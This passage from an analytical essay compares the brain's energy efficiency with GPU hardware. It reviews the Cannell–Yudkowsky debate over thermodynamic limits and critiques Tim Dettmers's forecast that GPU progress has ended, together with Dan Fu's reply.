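The usual estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and his main estimates ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Forethought estimates that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is consistent with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ because a brain working at that rate would reach the total in about 32 years. The table divides Carlsmith's figures by 20 watts and compares the results with dense 8-bit chip speeds.

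| Computing needed to match the brain (FLOP/s) | Efficiency at 20 watts (FLOP/J) | Compared with the H100 | Distance from the ten-erasure minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 times | 70 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 18 times | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,800 times | 7,000 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match the brain, the brain is 18 times as efficient as an H100 and only five to seven times as efficient as Rubin. That advantage is smaller than the improvement Ho and colleagues estimate is still possible with CMOS, so it would not show that hardware can exceed the CMOS limit. The brain would be evidence of that only if matching it took more than about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range but well above his central estimate. At the bottom of his range, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain.

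The comparison favours the chip, because the brain's 20 watts also cover memory and internal communication. A Blackwell data centre, including cooling and power conversion, delivers about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits. If it used a fifth of its peak speed, it would deliver 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J, and the brain would be about 125 times as efficient. Carlsmith also estimated how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, and the brain may not perform anywhere near that many multiplications.

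### Whether the brain is near its own limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, claimed in late 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from its thermodynamic limits, according to his critic Jacob Cannell. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of its energy limits, given its size. AI hardware as efficient as the brain could still improve vastly if Yudkowsky is right, but would have little room left to improve if Cannell is.

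The last column of the table supports Yudkowsky if the limit in question is the Landauer limit. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the gap is a factor of 700,000, or 5.8 orders of magnitude, and his range gives about four to eight orders. Cannell's figure is much smaller because he also requires reliable bits, analog multiplication and wires that lose their energy.

Cannell's first requirement is about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or roughly 39 kT) for a reliable bit. The main response, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts that a device needs this energy to hold a bit but points out that the device need not turn all that energy into heat. Jun and colleagues' trap experiment supports this objection, because erasing a bit protected by a 13 kT barrier gave off only 0.71 kT of heat.

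The second requirement concerns synapses, the connections between neurons, which Cannell treats as analog multipliers. On this model, each synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers for precision equivalent to 8 bits, and he calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt in total. Yudkowsky had objected that a brain cannot be near a thermodynamic limit when it pumps thousands of molecules and ions to send a single signal, but on Cannell's account precision requires numbers that large.

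That minimum doesn't apply to digital arithmetic. The response puts Cannell's figure at about 6,000 electronvolts per 8-bit multiplication, compared with a thermodynamic minimum of less than 0.32 electronvolts for a digital multiplication that erases 16 bits. Even 120 conventional switches at 63 kT each would use only about 200 electronvolts, before counting wires. The analog minimum is therefore a mechanism limit. It may explain why the brain works as it does, but it doesn't restrict a machine that multiplies in another way.

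The longest argument was about wires. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which loses energy when it copies a bit to the next. The model gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, and about 10 at 0.1 volts. The 1-volt figure agrees with measurements on real chips, which he takes as support for the model. The response objects that moving a bit does not erase it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

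A prize contest on the question attracted more than a hundred technical comments, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the strongest of them. Ege Erdil, one of the authors of the CMOS estimate, suggested looking for an ordinary cable that broke the bound. Another contestant found one. The calculation puts 1 watt of signal into 100 metres of thick coaxial cable, which loses about 0.9 watts as heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss per bit is then

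0.9 watts / (160 billion bits per second × 100,000 millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre

This is more than 150 times lower than the smaller of Cannell's two figures. The cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, and the calculation leaves out the electronics at either end. But the cable is an ordinary metal conductor, so the bound cannot hold for all metal wires.

The physicist Steven Byrnes, another of the winners, explained why the tile model is wrong. A signal crosses a 100-micrometre wire so quickly that if the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. No part of the wire holds an old bit that the next part has to overwrite. Byrnes argued that resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length determine everything about a wire's electrical behaviour.

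The capacitance formula also explains why Cannell's tile model seemed to work. A millimetre of typical chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads, so charging and draining it once at 1 volt takes 200 femtojoules, close to his figure. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, the formula gives 2 femtojoules at 0.1 volts, while the tile model gives 10. The two roughly agree at the voltages chips use but diverge at lower ones.

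Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which do not recover their energy, and that reversible or optical machines could do better. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggested something stronger, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That change removes much of his dispute with Yudkowsky, because Cannell is describing a mechanism limit and Yudkowsky a physical law. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk promoting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

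In a separate argument about heat, Cannell calculates that a brain ten times smaller in each direction, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. The calculation assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation, although he notes that blood and sweat actually cool it. By the same formula, an H100 would run at nearly 2,000 kelvin, well above the melting point of silicon. Liquid or moving air keeps it below 400 kelvin, so the formula is a poor guide to how small a cooled computer can be.

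Cannell's estimate for GPUs is closer to the mainstream. He calculated that a 2021 GPU used about 100 watts for switching that single-electron transistors could do with 1 watt, then reduced the possible improvement from 100-fold to about 10-fold to allow for wires. Ho and colleagues' one-standard-deviation range is 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The estimates differ partly because Cannell keeps the chip's logic unchanged, as the AI winter post does, while Ho and colleagues allow for circuits that need fewer switches.

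Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what fraction of the transistors is assumed to switch at each tick. In another LessWrong discussion, Cannell divided the power of NVIDIA's RTX 4090 among its 76 billion transistors, assumed that half of them switch at each tick, and got 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. He concluded that the chip was only a few times above the minimum for CMOS, which a published forecast had put at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. His opponent did the same calculation for an iPhone chip and got 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is below the forecast minimum. If only a tenth of the transistors switch, as Ho and colleagues assume, the iPhone chip is just above the minimum and the RTX 4090 is about 13 times above it.

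For chip designers, the most useful part of Cannell's analysis is about memory. The brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances. A GPU has to fetch the weights from memory, and there are about 10,000 times as many weights as outputs. Cannell estimates that fetching 10¹⁵ bits of weights 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. At 5 picojoules per bit, which is typical of current memory, it would take 500 kilowatts. The brain's example therefore suggests that chips could use much less energy by computing where the data are stored, even if the brain's arithmetic is no more efficient than a chip's.

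### Dettmers on the end of GPU progress

Tim Dettmers is an expert on low-precision arithmetic who developed QLoRA, a widely used way of adapting large models that stores their weights in 4 bits. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he says he left the field partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that GPUs as a whole are reaching diminishing returns too. He starts from the principle that computation is physical, but only some of his claims depend on physics.

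| Claim | Kind of limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data gets harder as chips grow | Mechanism | True of thin wires, but bandwidth is still rising |
| Number formats have reached their useful minimum | Engineering | Experts disagree |
| Performance per cost peaked around 2018 | Economic | Epoch AI's price data contradict it |
| Gains from better server racks will end in 2026 or 2027 | Engineering | Too early to tell |
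| One or two years of scaling remain | Economic | Too early to tell |

Dettmers's physical argument is about memory. A processor has to bring distant data to where it computes, and he says the difficulty grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain thin wire does grow this way, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. Designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow only in proportion to the length. He also points out that among caches, the small memories on a processor, the larger ones are slower even though they use the same technology, because their data are further away.

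He concludes that putting 10 exaflops of arithmetic on a chip would be easy but useless, because memory could not supply it with data. He is right about memory for most AI work, but he overlooks power when he calls the arithmetic easy. At Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, 10 exaflops would take more than 500 kilowatts, and no existing cooling system could remove that much heat from a single chip.

Dettmers lists six one-off features that he says GPUs added after their performance per cost peaked around 2018: 16-bit numbers, matrix-multiplication units, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. But NVIDIA's P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the V100 added matrix units in 2017. So three of the six came before the peak, when by his account GPUs were still improving in the ordinary way.

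His broader point is sound. Engineers cannot halve the precision of a number many more times, and smaller transistors contributed only a factor of three to Dally's 5,000-fold improvement. But the claim that GPUs have stopped improving leaves out most of what improved them. Buyers benefit from these features as much as from better transistors, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

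The newest format shows how these gains shrink. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8-bit to the company's 4-bit format changed its scores by only a point or two. Its score fell from 81 to 80 on a test of graduate-level science questions and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics test. A rival 4-bit format needed 36% more training text to match NVIDIA's result. Better design can therefore still improve a 4-bit format by tens of percent, but that is less than the doubling in speed from moving from 8 bits to 4.

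Rubin directly tests his prediction that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully", because it has no number format smaller than Blackwell's. Using dense figures, it is nearly four times as fast as the B200 at both 8 and 4 bits and 1.7 to 2.2 times as energy-efficient, which is a meaningful improvement. The prediction is much more accurate at 16 bits, where Rubin is less than twice as fast as the B200 and no more energy-efficient. Whether Rubin also improves performance per dollar depends on what buyers pay for it.

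Dettmers's forecast about scaling is an economic argument in physical language. Each equal step in an AI model's performance requires multiplying the computing used to train it. He says that better GPUs used to offset that growth, so costs rose only slowly. Now that GPUs have stopped improving, he argues, the cost has to multiply too. He expects this to become "physically infeasible" within one or two years, by the end of 2027 at the latest.

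Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If his premise were right and performance per dollar stopped improving, buyers would have to increase their spending by the same factor to keep up, from $60 billion a quarter at the end of 2025 to about $375 billion two years later. That is $1.5 trillion a year, which might well be unaffordable. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, its long-run rate, they would need to spend about $215 billion a quarter, and at the faster rate of 2023 to 2025, about $170 billion. So his conclusion might follow from his premise, but the evidence does not support the premise, and a lack of money is not a physical limit in either case.

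His comparison with biology contains the same confusion. He argues that human brains cannot grow because a pregnant woman's digestion could not supply a larger one with energy, and that digital computers are close to "the same limits". A limit on food supply does not apply to computers. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains, and its owner can sometimes connect another power plant.

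Dettmers has made a similar forecast before. In a LessWrong comment posted as tim_dettmers, he listed the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed, errors in printing small features, the speed of light and the slow improvement of on-chip memory. He called them "hard physical boundaries that we cannot alter" and expected chips to reach all of them within a couple of years. The comment is probably from 2020, because he mentions writing about the subject five years earlier, and his long essay comparing the brain with deep learning appeared in 2015.

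On that list, only the size of atoms and the speed of light are fixed by physical law, and neither stopped chips from improving in the 2020s. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, does 312 teraflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin does about 13 times as much at the same precision, and about 110 times as much with 4-bit numbers. He also wrote that two more orders of magnitude were realistic, which has held up well. His estimate of the remaining improvement was much better than his estimate of the date, which is a reason to be cautious about the new deadline.

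### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered Dettmers in December 2025. According to the summary of his case in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu also called the models available then a lagging indicator, because companies had trained them on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced a model.

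Fu's evidence is a stronger reply to Dettmers's claim about scaling than to his claim about chips. If models do not yet reflect the newest hardware, they can keep improving for some time after chips stop improving. But a program's speed is the chip's peak speed multiplied by utilization, and Fu's evidence concerns only utilization. Raising the peak speed takes better chips, because better software only brings a program closer to it.

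The 20% figure also depends on which peak one uses. DeepSeek reported training V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. That works out to roughly 340 teraflops per chip, which is 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak, in line with Fu's figure, but 35% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek used both formats, so part of the apparent waste comes from measuring 16-bit work against the 8-bit peak.

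Low utilization can be evidence for Dettmers's argument. When an H100 generates text, its multipliers are often idle because they are waiting for data from memory, which is the bottleneck he describes. In that case, better programming cannot raise utilization much unless it moves less data. Checking whether the connection to memory is also idle distinguishes wasted capacity from a hardware bottleneck. If the connection is already full, faster multipliers would not help.

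Software can sometimes reduce the traffic itself. FlashAttention, a well-known example that Fu helped to develop, rearranges part of a language model's calculation so that intermediate results stay in the chip's own small memory. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), in which Fu and Dettmers debated their essays, also covers speculative decoding. A small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together, so the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Both methods relieve the bottleneck on which Dettmers bases his case without changing the hardware.

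Dettmers accepts some of this. He writes that better software could let small operators run a model of about 300 billion weights as efficiently as the largest AI companies run theirs. His claim that hardware has no room left to improve therefore doesn't rule out further gains for users.

But utilization cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 20% to 100% would be a five-fold gain, equal to about six years of progress if chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. Real programs stay well below 100% because chips always spend some time exchanging data. Using the spare capacity Fu identifies would therefore be another one-off gain of the kind Dettmers describes, although a large one that requires no new factory.
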